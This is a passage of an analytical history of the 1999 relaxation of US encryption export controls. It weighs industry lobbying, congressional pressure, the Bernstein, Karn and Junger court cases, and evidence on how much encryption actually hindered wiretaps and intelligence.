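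In February 2000 Craig Elwell, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, explained why lost sales exaggerate the cost of export controls to the country. The workers and equipment that would have produced the exports can produce something else, though less efficiently. Studies of other trade restrictions suggested that the national loss was between 5 and 35 per cent of the lost sales. An earlier study had estimated that all American export controls, including those on computers and machine tools, prevented between $10 billion and $40 billion of exports in 1995. Elwell therefore put the national loss at between $500 million and $14 billion, and most likely between $2 billion and $4 billion.

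The Economic Strategy Institute's lowest estimate, $7 billion a year for encryption alone, was well above Elwell's likely range for all controlled products combined. The comparison is rough because the institute counted more kinds of loss and forecast losses for years when far more people would use the internet. Still, Elwell thought even the more generous versions of the SAFE bill would probably help the national economy only slightly.

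Export controls could provoke strong lobbying even if their national cost was modest. Elwell accepted that particular firms and industries lost more than the economy as a whole. Large software companies had a lot to gain from looser rules and the money to campaign for them.

Officials often asked these companies to prove the damage. Jim Bidzos, vice chair of Security Dynamics and former head of its subsidiary RSA Data Security, told the Senate Commerce Committee in June 1999 that by the time he could show lost market share, it would probably be too late to win it back. His concern was reasonable, because the first company to supply a banking system or set a technical standard could keep its advantage for years. But acting before the losses appeared meant relying on forecasts that nobody could yet check. Bidzos admitted at the same hearing that the industry had tended towards worst-case predictions,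 and accused the administration of doing the same.

### What participants remembered

The most direct evidence that industry was decisive comes from 11 interviews by Jarvis and Martin. They asked each person the same questions and considered four possible reasons for the end of key escrow: wider public knowledge of cryptography, the court cases, deadlock in Congress, and the industry's fear of losing foreign markets. They concluded that the industry's fear was most likely the decisive reason and that the other three mattered much less.

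Foreign governments had made this fear more credible. In 1997 the United States sought support for key escrow in the OECD, an organisation of 29 mostly wealthy countries. France backed the American proposal, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil-liberties grounds. Britain backed away after Labour came to power that year. The OECD's policy paper did not support escrow. In October the European Commission rejected escrow, warning that people who feared being monitored might stay offline.

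American companies could now point out that even allied governments did not want the products Washington was asking them to build. Jim Dempsey and Marc Rotenberg, who both worked for digital-rights groups in the 1990s, remembered the OECD's position as especially influential in Washington.

Bruce McConnell, co-chair of the interagency encryption committee, told Jarvis and Martin that industry was "the strongest voice and the biggest factor" in the end of escrow. Privacy groups also argued against escrow, but officials were more receptive to the commercial argument. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, thought industry had played perhaps the largest role. She added that the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption, despite what it said in public.

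William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, called "fierce industry resistance" one important cause among several, because everyone understood that escrow would fail if companies did not want to make it work. He also thought it was better for foreigners to buy an American encryption product than an Israeli, Russian or French one that the US government knew nothing about.

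Stewart Baker, the former NSA lawyer, said Microsoft led the effort, mostly through trade associations it dominated. Technology companies also supported civil-liberties groups, and Baker doubted those groups could have won without them. But he said "nobody looked too closely" at the claim that foreigners would refuse escrowed products. A company might have sold them in Turkey, for example, with the keys held there under the control of Turkish courts. The companies said this would not work, and nobody was going to trust the NSA's opinion of a market.

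Baker's complaint supports the view that the industry was powerful, though it casts doubt on whether the industry was right. Dempsey agreed that the industry's argument became almost impossible to overcome, "whether that argument was true or not".

The one dissenter was Richard George, a technical director in the part of the NSA that protects American communications. George did not see industry as a big influence and gave more weight to the court rulings and public anger about privacy. Jarvis and Martin question whether George could see much of the lobbying from that position. The same doubt applies to some witnesses who agreed with them. Baker had left the NSA's legal post in 1994, and McConnell's time as co-chair ended in 1997. Of the 11, only Reinsch was running export policy when the administration lifted the controls.

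Jarvis and Martin date the end of key escrow to about 1997, two years before the announcement on export controls. They asked specifically about industry, private cryptographers and the court cases, and included an open question about the main reason. They never asked whether officials had come to see the harm from encryption as tolerable, so their study provides little evidence for or against that explanation.

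A more serious problem with applying their conclusion to the export controls is that companies could defeat escrow by stalling, but had no such power over licensing. Escrow needed companies to build the products and customers to buy them. In October 1996, 11 companies formed an alliance to develop exportable products with key recovery, and it grew to more than 50. RSA Data Security was a founding member, yet within a year Bidzos was attacking key recovery in the New York Times. He later said that some members had joined only to avoid flatly refusing the government.

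Companies could not stall the export controls in this way. They needed a licence whether they liked the policy or not, and only the administration, Congress or the courts could change that. Bidzos recalled that President Clinton told him at a meeting in late 1997 that Bidzos had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, NSA and FBI were all urging caution. If he remembered this correctly, the industry had persuaded the president, yet the controls lasted almost two more years.

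### The SAFE bill

The industry directed much of its lobbying at Congress. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations formed Americans for Computer Privacy to campaign against the controls. Its members included Microsoft, America Online and the National Rifle Association.

The industry's main hope in the House of Representatives was the SAFE bill, sponsored by Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican. An earlier version had gone through five committees in 1997, but two of them rewrote it to keep or tighten the controls, and it never reached a vote of the full House. Goodlatte introduced a new version in February 1999, which eventually had 257 cosponsors, well over half of the 435 members.

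The bill went to the same five committees and again came out in five versions, which the Congressional Research Service describes. The Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations committees voted to loosen export controls. The Commerce Committee's version would also have made it a crime to disobey a court order to decrypt information, which angered privacy groups. The International Relations Committee wanted officials to consult law enforcement agencies before licensing exports to major drug-producing countries.

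The Armed Services and Intelligence committees instead approved versions that gave the president more power to restrict exports. The Intelligence Committee's version also added money for an FBI technical centre and detailed penalties for using encryption in a crime. On 23 July all five versions went to the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor, and the House took no further action.

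The administration opposed the bill throughout. In May, Reinsch told the House Commerce Committee that it went far beyond anything the administration could "entertain". Less than four months later, the administration announced its own sweeping relaxation of the export controls.

Opinion in the Senate was also moving toward looser controls. In 1997 John McCain, the Arizona Republican who chaired its Commerce Committee, sponsored a bill that encouraged key recovery and was close to the administration's policy. In April 1999 he introduced the PROTECT Act, which would have immediately freed exports of encryption up to 64 bits and allowed exports of 128-bit products using a new federal standard by 2002.

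John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat who also sat on the Intelligence Committee, cosponsored the act and said at the June hearing that he had changed his mind. He had hoped the controls would slow the spread of encryption and shape demand abroad. He now thought the United States could not control the market alone, and cited the new count of 805 foreign products. The committee approved the bill two weeks later.

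Even so, Congress probably could not have forced the change that year. The journalist Declan McCullagh argued in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (1999), the day after the September announcement, that the prospect of a House vote was not enough to explain it. Opponents in the Senate could have filibustered the bill, and President Clinton had threatened to veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. The bill had 257 cosponsors, and it was unclear which of its five versions the House would vote on.

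But a bill can put pressure on a president without becoming law. A successful House vote might have forced Clinton to veto a popular measure shortly before an election. Billy Tauzin, the Louisiana Republican who chaired the May hearing, complained that the administration changed its policy slightly whenever political pressure grew too strong. Reinsch preferred regulations to a statute because officials could adjust them as technology changed. Acting before a vote let the administration keep that freedom. This is a plausible reason for the timing, but it depends on how seriously officials took a bill that had been stuck in the Rules Committee since July.

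### Gore and Silicon Valley

Vice President Gore had a more personal reason to end the dispute. He was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support, but he was closely associated with the controls. Baker recalled that Gore had admired key escrow as an elegant way to avoid difficult compromises. Gore had also announced the limited concessions of 1996 and 1998. The USIS Washington File's *Transcript* (1998), from the government's news service for foreign audiences, presents the 1998 concessions as a compromise between business, law enforcement and national security.

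McCullagh noticed that Gore happened to be in Silicon Valley around the time of the September 1999 announcement, but doubted that encryption mattered enough to technology executives to be decisive. They were angry about the rules Gore had supported, but cared more about internet taxes and legal liability for the Year 2000 bug. The argument that Gore's campaign was the decisive cause therefore rests on a motive and a coincidence of dates.

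Deputy defense secretary John Hamre denied that corporate pressure was behind the change. His denial proves little by itself, since an official would be unlikely to admit to trading security for campaign support. His claim that the Defense Department wrote the first draft is more useful because, if true, it means the department had its own reasons for wanting a new policy and Gore's advisers did not simply overrule it.

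The Commerce Department's account changed in the industry's favour. Its report covering 1998 had disputed the companies' claims of lost sales. The next one, the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), says that the new policy "responds to international marketplace developments" and is meant to preserve American technological leadership. The report leaves out the earlier argument that foreign competition was no serious threat. However, the bureau wrote it after the decision, when it had a new policy to defend.

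Industry also had a direct route to the officials working on the policy. William Crowell, who ran the security company Cylink, chaired the Export Council subcommittee. According to *PECSENC Report* (Crowell, 1999), the subcommittee sent new recommendations to the Commerce Department in July 1999 for an interagency working group to consider. It forwarded them to the commerce secretary on 25 August, three weeks before the announcement. After companies and privacy groups criticised the department's draft rules, it expanded parts of them before issuing the final version in January 2000, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

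### Whether lost sales were a separate cause

McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that by late 1997 the general feeling in government was that the horses were out of the barn, so "why are we trying to hold back American industry?" His remark combines two explanations, that encryption had already spread beyond the government's control and that American companies were losing money because of a policy that could not reverse this.

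Lost sales and unenforceability are connected because an American company can lose a sale to a foreign rival only if the rival sells something comparable. When a customer bought strong encryption from the rival instead, the control had also failed to keep it from that customer. Without foreign suppliers, customers would have had to accept weaker American products or go without, and the lobbyists would have lost their best argument.

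Reinsch compared encryption with supercomputers, machine tools and biotechnology, which the government controlled even though foreign versions existed. Bidzos replied that building a supercomputer took rare skills and expensive factories, but writing an encryption program took a high-school textbook and a personal computer.

Some costs did not depend on foreign competition, though. If a foreign company stayed off the internet because it could not buy strong encryption, American firms lost a customer even though the control had worked as intended. Uncertainty was expensive too. David Aucsmith, Intel's chief security architect, told senators that he was designing a processor for 2003 and had to make a billion-dollar bet on whether the company could export it.

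Lost sales show that some customers had found a way around the controls, but the controls could still have been delaying most of the market. Brokat won over banks, for example, while many browser users kept the weak encryption they had. Lance Hoffman, who led the 1999 survey of foreign products, told the senators that American controls had been "marginally effective" in limiting the development of encryption overseas.

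In principle, the US government could have reduced American firms' lost sales without giving up the controls by persuading other countries to adopt similar ones. It tried through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 1998 the members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. If every member had refused the same exports as the United States, American firms would have lost fewer sales and strong encryption would have spread more slowly.

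But the agreement only required governments to review these exports, and each could decide what to approve. Germany had allowed exports of 56-bit encryption to almost any country since 1996. In May 1999, the House Commerce Committee's chairman, Tom Bliley, complained that American diplomacy had produced little beyond vague promises. As long as other governments were more willing to approve exports, the United States could do little to reduce the cost of its controls to American companies or to keep foreign customers from avoiding them.

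The industry based its argument on foreign supply, and the growth of the internet made that argument urgent. According to Reinsch, the number of computers connected to the internet rose from 5.8 million in January 1995 to 43.2 million four years later. The government had tolerated leaks since 1991, when few businesses needed encryption. It would probably have tolerated them for longer if large companies had not been losing valuable business and persuading Congress to take their side.

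Industry pressure, together with the foreign competition that strengthened it, was therefore likely a decisive cause. But the same companies had made much the same argument in 1996 and 1998 and won only partial concessions. Industry pressure alone does not explain why the security agencies, which had held out against the president's sympathies in 1997, accepted a much larger change in 1999.

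## The case that the courts forced the change

On 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules for encryption software violated the First Amendment. The ruling came between the government's limited concessions of September 1998 and the much larger ones a year later.

### Why a licence to publish is a constitutional problem

A prior restraint is a rule that stops people from publishing something until an official allows it. American courts tolerate this less than almost any other limit on speech. In the May 1999 ruling in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher gave two reasons for distrusting licences to speak: officials can abuse their power without anyone noticing, and people may censor themselves to avoid a refusal. She cited software vendors who told the National Research Council that they avoided criticising the licensing process in public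 because they were at the mercy of the officials who ran it.

Courts therefore presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional, but the government can overcome the presumption in two ways. One is to limit officials' power with strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and must go to court to prove that a ban is justified, and that a judge must review the decision promptly. The other way is to prove that publication would cause immediate and very serious harm to the country.

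Requiring a licence to export encryption source code raised a free speech question that licensing missile exports does not, because programmers read code for the ideas in it as well as run it. The rules also treated putting code on a website as an export unless the owner took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. In practice, a programmer who wanted to share encryption code online needed the government's permission to publish.

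### Bernstein's encryption program

As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the government controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which convert data into a short code that nobody can convert back. He wrote a program called Snuffle that could turn such a function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction made no sense. The source code, which filled less than four printed pages, left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

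In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his work. Officials told him he needed a licence for the code, a plain-English version of it, and his academic paper. They withdrew the claim about the paper in June 1995, after he sued with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

In April 1996 Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal district judge in California, ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that source code was speech. On 9 December she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint (Patel 1996). But President Clinton had already ordered the transfer of encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, so she struck down rules that the government was about to replace.

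Bernstein then challenged the Commerce Department's rules, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) ruled for him again on 25 August. Patel objected that the department had singled out encryption, since it exempted other software that was already public or came from basic research.

However, Patel rejected Bernstein's argument that the emergency law behind the controls did not authorise them. She also wrote that officials might be able to regulate source code if they respected the First Amendment. The Justice Department then won a stay, which kept the rules in force during its appeal.

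### The appeals court ruling

Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, heard the appeal and upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government hardly disputed this, but argued that source code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer without conveying information to anyone.

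Fletcher answered that programmers write source code partly for people to read, since a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine follows. She also denied that speech loses its protection just because it has a practical function. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license talking.

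The licensing rules then failed the procedural test. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who faced no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department, again with no firm deadline, but could not go to court. Officials only had to decide whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests, which in Fletcher's view left them free to decide as they liked.

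Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. It covered source code as cryptographers used it, and she took no view on object code, the form in which companies sold most of their software. But the Commerce Department's rules for software, equipment and technical knowledge were closely connected, and the judges refused to rewrite them line by line to save the lawful parts. According to the full opinion, they therefore upheld the whole of Patel's declaration, which also covered encryption devices and technology. The declaration directly protected only what Bernstein himself published.

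Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that most people wanted to use it rather than discuss it. He thought Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work but could not challenge the rules as a whole. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but saw some merit in Nelson's argument, and suggested the Supreme Court might want to review the case.

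The ruling never took effect. On 30 September, two weeks after the White House announced its new policy, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court sent the case back to the original three judges in January 2000 to consider the new export rules, and in February the Commerce Department told Bernstein he could post his code. He continued to challenge the remaining requirements until a judge dismissed the case in October 2003, inviting him to return if the government made a concrete threat.

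### Karn's disk and Junger's website

Phil Karn's case tested whether the government could treat code on disk differently from the same code on paper. The State Department had cleared the book *Applied Cryptography* for export in March 1994, but classified Karn's diskette of the code printed in it as a munition.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) ruled for the government on 22 March 1996, about three weeks before Patel's first decision. He was willing to assume that the code was speech, but he found that the government wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages and did not object to any idea the code expressed. Rules not aimed at ideas face a more lenient test, which the Supreme Court set in *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about burning draft cards. They must serve an important government interest and restrict speech no more than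 that interest requires.

Karn argued that the control was pointless because people abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider this, calling it a disagreement with the president's foreign policy. He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn had admitted that using the printed code took more time and effort. Karn appealed, but the case went back to the district court after the Commerce Department took over licensing. That court later ordered a hearing on whether the difference between the disk and the book mattered to someone building an encryption system.

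The Commerce Department exempted printed code from its controls but reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the department told him that it controlled four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence to send the book abroad electronically with such code in it.

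On 2 July 1998, Judge James Gwin ruled for the government in *Junger v. Daley*. According to the legal digest Internet Library, he rejected Patel's reasoning and held that source code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit appeals court unanimously reversed him on 4 April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin, writing for the court, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The government had changed its rules by then, so the court sent Junger's case back for a decision on the new rules.

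### A way to avoid the Supreme Court

The Electronic Frontier Foundation credits Bernstein's case with establishing that code is speech. If the Supreme Court had agreed, the government might have lost all power to license encryption source code. Diffie and Landau count this danger among the reasons the policy changed. In their view, the new rules let the government argue that the courts had nothing left to decide, which indefinitely postponed a defeat it feared. They write that the court declared the case moot, while the Congressional Research Service says it sent the case back for reconsideration. On either account, the Supreme Court never heard the case.

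A defeat there could have affected far more than academic research. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999), a law firm's commentary from that May, argued that it would often make little sense to control a finished program if anyone could export its source code, because a foreign company could turn the code into a working product. The lawyers expected a final victory for Bernstein to force the government to rethink the controls.

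Rule changes had also interrupted these cases before. The transfer of encryption controls to the Commerce Department in 1996 made Bernstein restart his challenge against new rules and sent Karn back to the district court. The rules of January 2000 delayed both Bernstein and Junger. This pattern fits Diffie and Landau's account, but does not show that officials changed the rules for legal reasons. Vice President Gore had announced the 1996 transfer as part of the bargain over key recovery. For the later change, Diffie and Landau cite no official who mentioned the Supreme Court.

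### Whether the rulings required so large a change

No final ruling bound the government in September 1999. Its defeat in Bernstein's case was still under appeal, and it had won against Karn and Junger in the district courts. The lawyers writing for FindLaw expected the Supreme Court to take up the question but to rule narrowly enough to avoid striking down the whole system. They advised companies to keep applying for licences.

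The administration could also have reduced the legal risk with a much smaller change. It could have exempted published source code and kept the limits on commercial products. The appeals judges assumed that the Commerce Department would have controlled equipment and object code even if it had no power over source code. The administration could also have kept licensing source code but added firm deadlines and judicial review.

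Both solutions had drawbacks for the government. The NSA would probably have disliked explaining to judges why a particular program was dangerous, and an exemption for source code would have helped open-source programmers abroad. But most software companies kept their source code secret, so exempting published code would not have freed their products from the controls. The administration instead let companies sell finished products with keys of any length, which no court had ordered it to do.

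Policy had not followed the courts before 1999 either. After Patel struck down the State Department's rules in December 1996, the Commerce Department issued new ones that still required a licence. In July 1998 the government won Junger's case, yet two months later it loosened the controls on 56-bit products. Industry pressure explains that sequence better. The May 1999 ruling was a greater threat because it came from an appeals court. But if the government had won the 1999 case, it would still have faced foreign competition and the SAFE bill.

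Bruce McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that policy papers for senior officials never mentioned the cases as a material factor. His account is weak evidence about 1999, because he was discussing key escrow and had left his post before the appeals court ruled.

The court rulings were probably not decisive for commercial encryption, but they may have been for published source code, which the January 2000 rules let people post if they notified the government.

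### How much harm the judges required

The courts applied different standards, so evidence of a graver danger would have helped the government more in some cases than in others. In Bernstein's case, the government could have defended the licences by proving that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Two justices set out this standard in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Another justice gave endangering a transport ship already at sea as an example of sufficient harm.

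The government did not argue on appeal that encryption code met this standard, so Fletcher never had to weigh evidence of the harm. According to Jarvis and Martin, Patel had already found that the government's justification did not meet the standard.

The standard would have been very hard to meet. Officials feared a gradual loss of foreign intelligence, which no single publication would cause, and proving that the loss was larger than people thought would not have proved that it was immediate. The link to violence was also indirect. A terrorist who downloaded Snuffle would have had to finish the program, use it to hide a plot, and then carry out an attack that the government could have stopped if it had been able to read the messages.

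The government would have a stronger argument if a publication could cause mass deaths soon after its release. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Fletcher cited that decision when she described the national security exception. The government dropped the case after another article on the subject appeared. Diffie and Landau believe it did so because it was almost certain to lose.

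Proof that one document was extremely dangerous could have justified stopping that document, but it probably would not have saved the encryption rules. The rules required a licence for encryption code in general, with no firm deadline for decisions and no judicial review, so Fletcher's objections to those procedures would have remained.

In Karn's case the government needed much less evidence. Richey accepted the president's judgment that the spread of encryption was harmful and refused to examine the actual injury to national security, so the government could win without showing that the danger was grave.

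Martin's approach in Junger's case was between the two. He accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but said the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rules would reduce them "in a direct and material way". Evidence of a worse danger would have helped the government meet the first requirement, but not the second if foreigners could easily get the same code elsewhere. An unenforceable control might therefore have failed in court however serious the harm.

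## The case that the harm was too modest to justify the cost

A government can give up a policy that still works if the policy does more harm than good. According to this explanation, officials weighed the benefits of secure commerce and a strong software industry against the messages that police and intelligence agencies would no longer be able to read, and decided that the country could bear the loss.

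According to *Public Policy Tradeoff*, an article on the national security news site The Cipher Brief, the White House knew that the agencies would collect less from the internet but thought secure communications were worth the loss. The damage to collection turned out to be minimal because encryption cost extra, was hard to set up and slowed computers down, so very few people used it. The FBI and the NSA had predicted disaster, but they adjusted and "ended up better off than before".

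The article refers to leaks from 2013 and cites no official or document from the 1990s, so it is weak evidence of what anyone thought in 1999. Even if the damage was small, officials may have expected it to be large. Better evidence comes from a panel that saw the government's secret case in 1996 and from what officials told Congress and the press in the summer of 1999.

### A panel that heard the classified case

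The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) was the full study that Congress had ordered in 1993. The Defense and Commerce departments paid for it. Kenneth Dam, a law professor at the University of Chicago, chaired the panel of 16. The council chose members with very different sympathies, including Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA, and Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer.

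Thirteen of the panel's 16 members had security clearances and received classified briefings. This mattered because officials often defended the controls by saying that critics would agree with them if they knew the secret facts. The panel tried to ask the questions suspicious outsiders would have asked. The agencies assured the members that they had heard everything relevant, and members who already knew the agencies' work noticed nothing that contradicted their experience. The cleared members agreed that the secret details mattered for particular operations but that people could debate the policy sensibly without them.

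The National Research Council's panel concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Because encryption also prevents crime, the panel did not see this as a choice between business and security. Its *Executive Summary* cites a government finding that technical operations, such as intercepting calls and breaking into computers, accounted for most of the industrial information that American companies lost. Encryption could stop some of that spying and help protect banks, power grids and air traffic control. The panel had to weigh those benefits against the investigations that encryption would obstruct.

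The panel expected encryption to significantly impair some criminal investigations and make foreign intelligence harder to collect. It therefore recommended relaxing the controls in stages without abolishing them. Under its proposal, firms could easily export 56-bit products but could sell stronger ones only to approved companies that agreed to provide decrypted information when the law required it. The remaining controls would "buy time" for the agencies to adjust.

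One passage suggests that the panel did not yet consider encryption a serious obstacle for the police. The panel advised against promoting key escrow aggressively, partly because nobody had shown that escrow would solve law enforcement's worst problems. It wanted the government to try escrow on its own systems first, to gain experience in case encrypted communications ever came "to pose a significant problem for law enforcement".

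However, the panel based its conclusion partly on the size of the harm and partly on its view that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run. In the final chapter, the National Research Council explains that export controls could slow the spread of products but not contain knowledge. A reader could accept the recommendations for either reason.

The administration did not adopt the panel's view either. Four months after the study appeared, Vice President Gore made 56-bit exports conditional on key recovery, although the panel had recommended freeing them and had warned against pushing escrow on an unwilling market. The study shows that well-informed people could judge the harm bearable in 1996, but not that the officials in charge did.

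### What officials said they feared

Law enforcement officials had described the danger in much stronger terms. In a classified 1992 report quoted by Jarvis and Martin, the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for crime. It wanted to ban encryption that police could not decode in real time. According to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997), Ed Appel, the National Security Council's director for counterintelligence programmes, told a conference in early 1997 that law enforcement could not function if unbreakable encryption became universal.

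In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 1998, Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, was as worried about encrypted records as about encrypted telephone calls (Litt 1998, *Privacy in a Digital Age*). As a prosecutor, he had used drug dealers' notebooks to convict them and identify the rest of the ring. If a dealer kept the same records on a computer with strong encryption, police could seize the machine but be unable to read them.

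Litt said people who exchanged child pornography were already using encryption and that common products were too strong for the government to break. But much of his warning was about what would happen once encryption became a standard feature. He mentioned that Ramzi Yousef, who planned the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, had used a laptop, but did not say whether encryption had kept investigators from reading it.

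The intelligence agencies worried instead about military operations. On 1 July 1999 John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, and Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, testified against the SAFE bill (House Committee on Armed Services, *U.S. Encryption Policy*, 1999). Hamre said that unregulated release of the strongest encryption would "put more troops' lives at risk". He said that difficulty in getting at the enemy's communications had significantly affected the 11-week air campaign over Kosovo, which the United States had just finished.

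McNamara stressed that even if the NSA eventually decoded an intercepted message, the result would be worthless to a commander who received it too late. She told the committee that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted, and that adversaries who had relied on open channels would start using encryption if the controls ended. She was predicting a large loss, most of which had not happened yet. She offered to give details in a classified hearing.

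### How often encryption stopped a wiretap

Officials had made these warnings for years without an official count of the wiretaps that encryption had defeated. Congress did not require one until 2000, when it told the federal courts to report how often investigators encountered encryption and whether it kept them from reading or hearing the messages. President Clinton had signed the bill by early May, as McCullagh (2000) reported in *Clinton signs bill to count wiretaps that encounter encryption*. By then, the new export rules had been in force for more than three months, so the count could not have influenced them.

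The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts published the first results in April 2001. Federal and state investigators completed 1,190 wiretaps in 2000 and encountered encryption in 22 of them, or just under 2 per cent. Encryption did not prevent them from getting the plain text in any of the 22.

The following years were similar. Investigators encountered encryption in 16 wiretaps that ended in 2001, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2001*. Judges authorised 1,491 wiretaps that year, according to the office's *Wiretaps Increased in 2001, With Majority Tied to Drug-Related Investigations* (2002). Its *Wiretap Report 2002* added 16 new cases and 18 late reports from earlier years. For 2003 there was just one case, in a state investigation, according to a passage that Reinhold (2004) quoted in *No encryption in federal wiretaps in 2003*, a message to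 a cryptography mailing list. Investigators got the plain text in all 73 cases in the four annual reports.

These figures fit Dorothy Denning's recollection that the FBI was having little trouble with encryption in the 1990s, despite what it said in public. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that freeing exports would quickly cripple the police. Strong American products had been legally available to almost any private buyer abroad since January 2000, and American criminals had never needed an export licence to use them.

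But the reports cover only part of the harm that officials feared. In 2000, three-quarters of the wiretaps were for drug cases, and 60 per cent were for portable devices such as mobile phones and pagers. Criminals could more easily get strong encryption for a computer than for those devices. The totals also leave out seized computers, which were Litt's main example. An investigator who expected to hear only scrambled noise might not have asked for a wiretap. Prosecutors also filed their reports on 23 of the 2000 wiretaps too late for publication, or had not filed them.

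The figures also cover only wiretaps in criminal cases, not interception by the NSA. No public statistics show whether foreign armies and terrorist groups became harder to overhear after 1999. The Cipher Brief's claim that the damage was minimal is plausible, because Diffie and Landau found in 2000 that encryption protected only a tiny share of the world's communications. But neither source measured what the NSA lost.

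The harm may also have taken too long to appear in four years of reports. Stewart Baker, the former NSA lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin in 2021 that the agency had been right. In his view, criminals and terrorists were by then misusing strong encryption, and the world was only starting to feel the effects of putting it in mass-market products. If so, the controls ended during the long gap between the spread of encryption software and its routine use. Officials reviewing their current cases in 1999 would have seen little damage, even if the forecasts were correct.

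### Why the Defense Department wanted strong encryption

The Defense Department had its own reasons to want strong encryption in ordinary products. Secretary of Defense William Cohen, Attorney General Janet Reno and colleagues explained them in *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (1999), a report to the president that accompanied the new policy. Twenty years earlier, the department had run largely its own communications systems over government-owned circuits. By 1999, its staff used 2.1 million computers on more than 10,000 networks, and 95 per cent of its communications used public circuits or commercial software and equipment.

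A weakness in a commercial product could therefore expose military messages. Hamre told the House Committee on Armed Services that some American communications had been compromised during the Kosovo campaign, in which American forces had also struggled to intercept the enemy's. The Defense Department had set aside more than $500 million for a security system that would use a range of encryption products and check the identity of everyone on its networks.

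This makes it easier to believe Hamre's statement that his department wrote the first draft of the new policy. He repeated the point about vulnerability at the September announcement, recorded in the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), saying that no organisation used computer networks on a larger scale than the Defense Department and that it was as exposed as anyone else. Weak encryption in commercial products therefore threatened the department's security as well as commercial interests.

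Still, the department could already buy the strongest American products, because the controls applied only to exports. Neither Hamre nor the report explained why the department needed foreigners to have them too. The most likely reason is that the export rules had also weakened the ordinary software that companies sold at home, including to the department. The report did mention the need to exchange accurate and authentic information with allies, which would be easier if both sides could use the same products.

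Hamre gave another security reason in July, when he said he wanted American companies to dominate the world market because this was good for national security as well as for business. American sales also helped the NSA, which learned how a product worked when it reviewed an application to export it, and McNamara valued that knowledge. The agency would not learn this way about a product from a foreign company that never applied to Washington.

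These interests offset some of the harm of giving up the controls, but they were not new in September. When Hamre opposed the SAFE bill in July, he told the committee that his department had to both encrypt its own messages and read other people's. One of his main complaints was that the bill would have stopped the government from using key recovery on its own networks. For example, he wanted to be able to reconstruct a dishonest employee's encrypted transactions at a payment centre in Columbus, Ohio, that paid out about $43 million an hour.

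### Other ways to get at the messages

Officials could accept stronger encryption more easily if they had other ways around it. For the police, the main proposal was the Technical Support Center, an FBI unit that would help federal, state and local investigators get usable evidence from encrypted material. Reno said at the White House briefing that industry representatives had suggested the idea about a year earlier. The bill the administration sent to Congress that day would have authorised money for the centre and protected its methods from disclosure, so that using a technique in one trial would not ruin it for later cases.

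The centre could not rely on trying every key. Litt explained in 1998 that decoding one message encrypted with a 56-bit key had taken 14,000 personal computers more than four months. No realistic budget could have made that approach work against 128-bit keys. Litt used this difficulty to argue that the only responsible answer was encryption with a built-in way for the authorities to recover the message. Eighteen months later the administration proposed not to require this.

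The Cipher Brief describes two ways investigators could instead get messages without attacking the encryption directly. Some companies encrypt their customers' messages but can still read them, so the FBI can get the contents with a warrant. When only the sender and recipient can read a message, an agency may still be able to infect one of their devices and copy the text before encryption or after decryption. Both methods take more work than listening in, and they are better suited to targeting particular suspects than to monitoring ordinary traffic in bulk.

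Reno refused to say which methods the government planned to use. When a reporter asked whether the government could decode a terrorist's message if the key was longer than 64 bits, she said officials had looked at this carefully and thought it would be possible. Earlier in the briefing she had been less certain, saying they were "hopeful" that their existing legal powers would be enough. The bill gave investigators no new powers to obtain evidence, and reporters asked twice where the stronger tools were.

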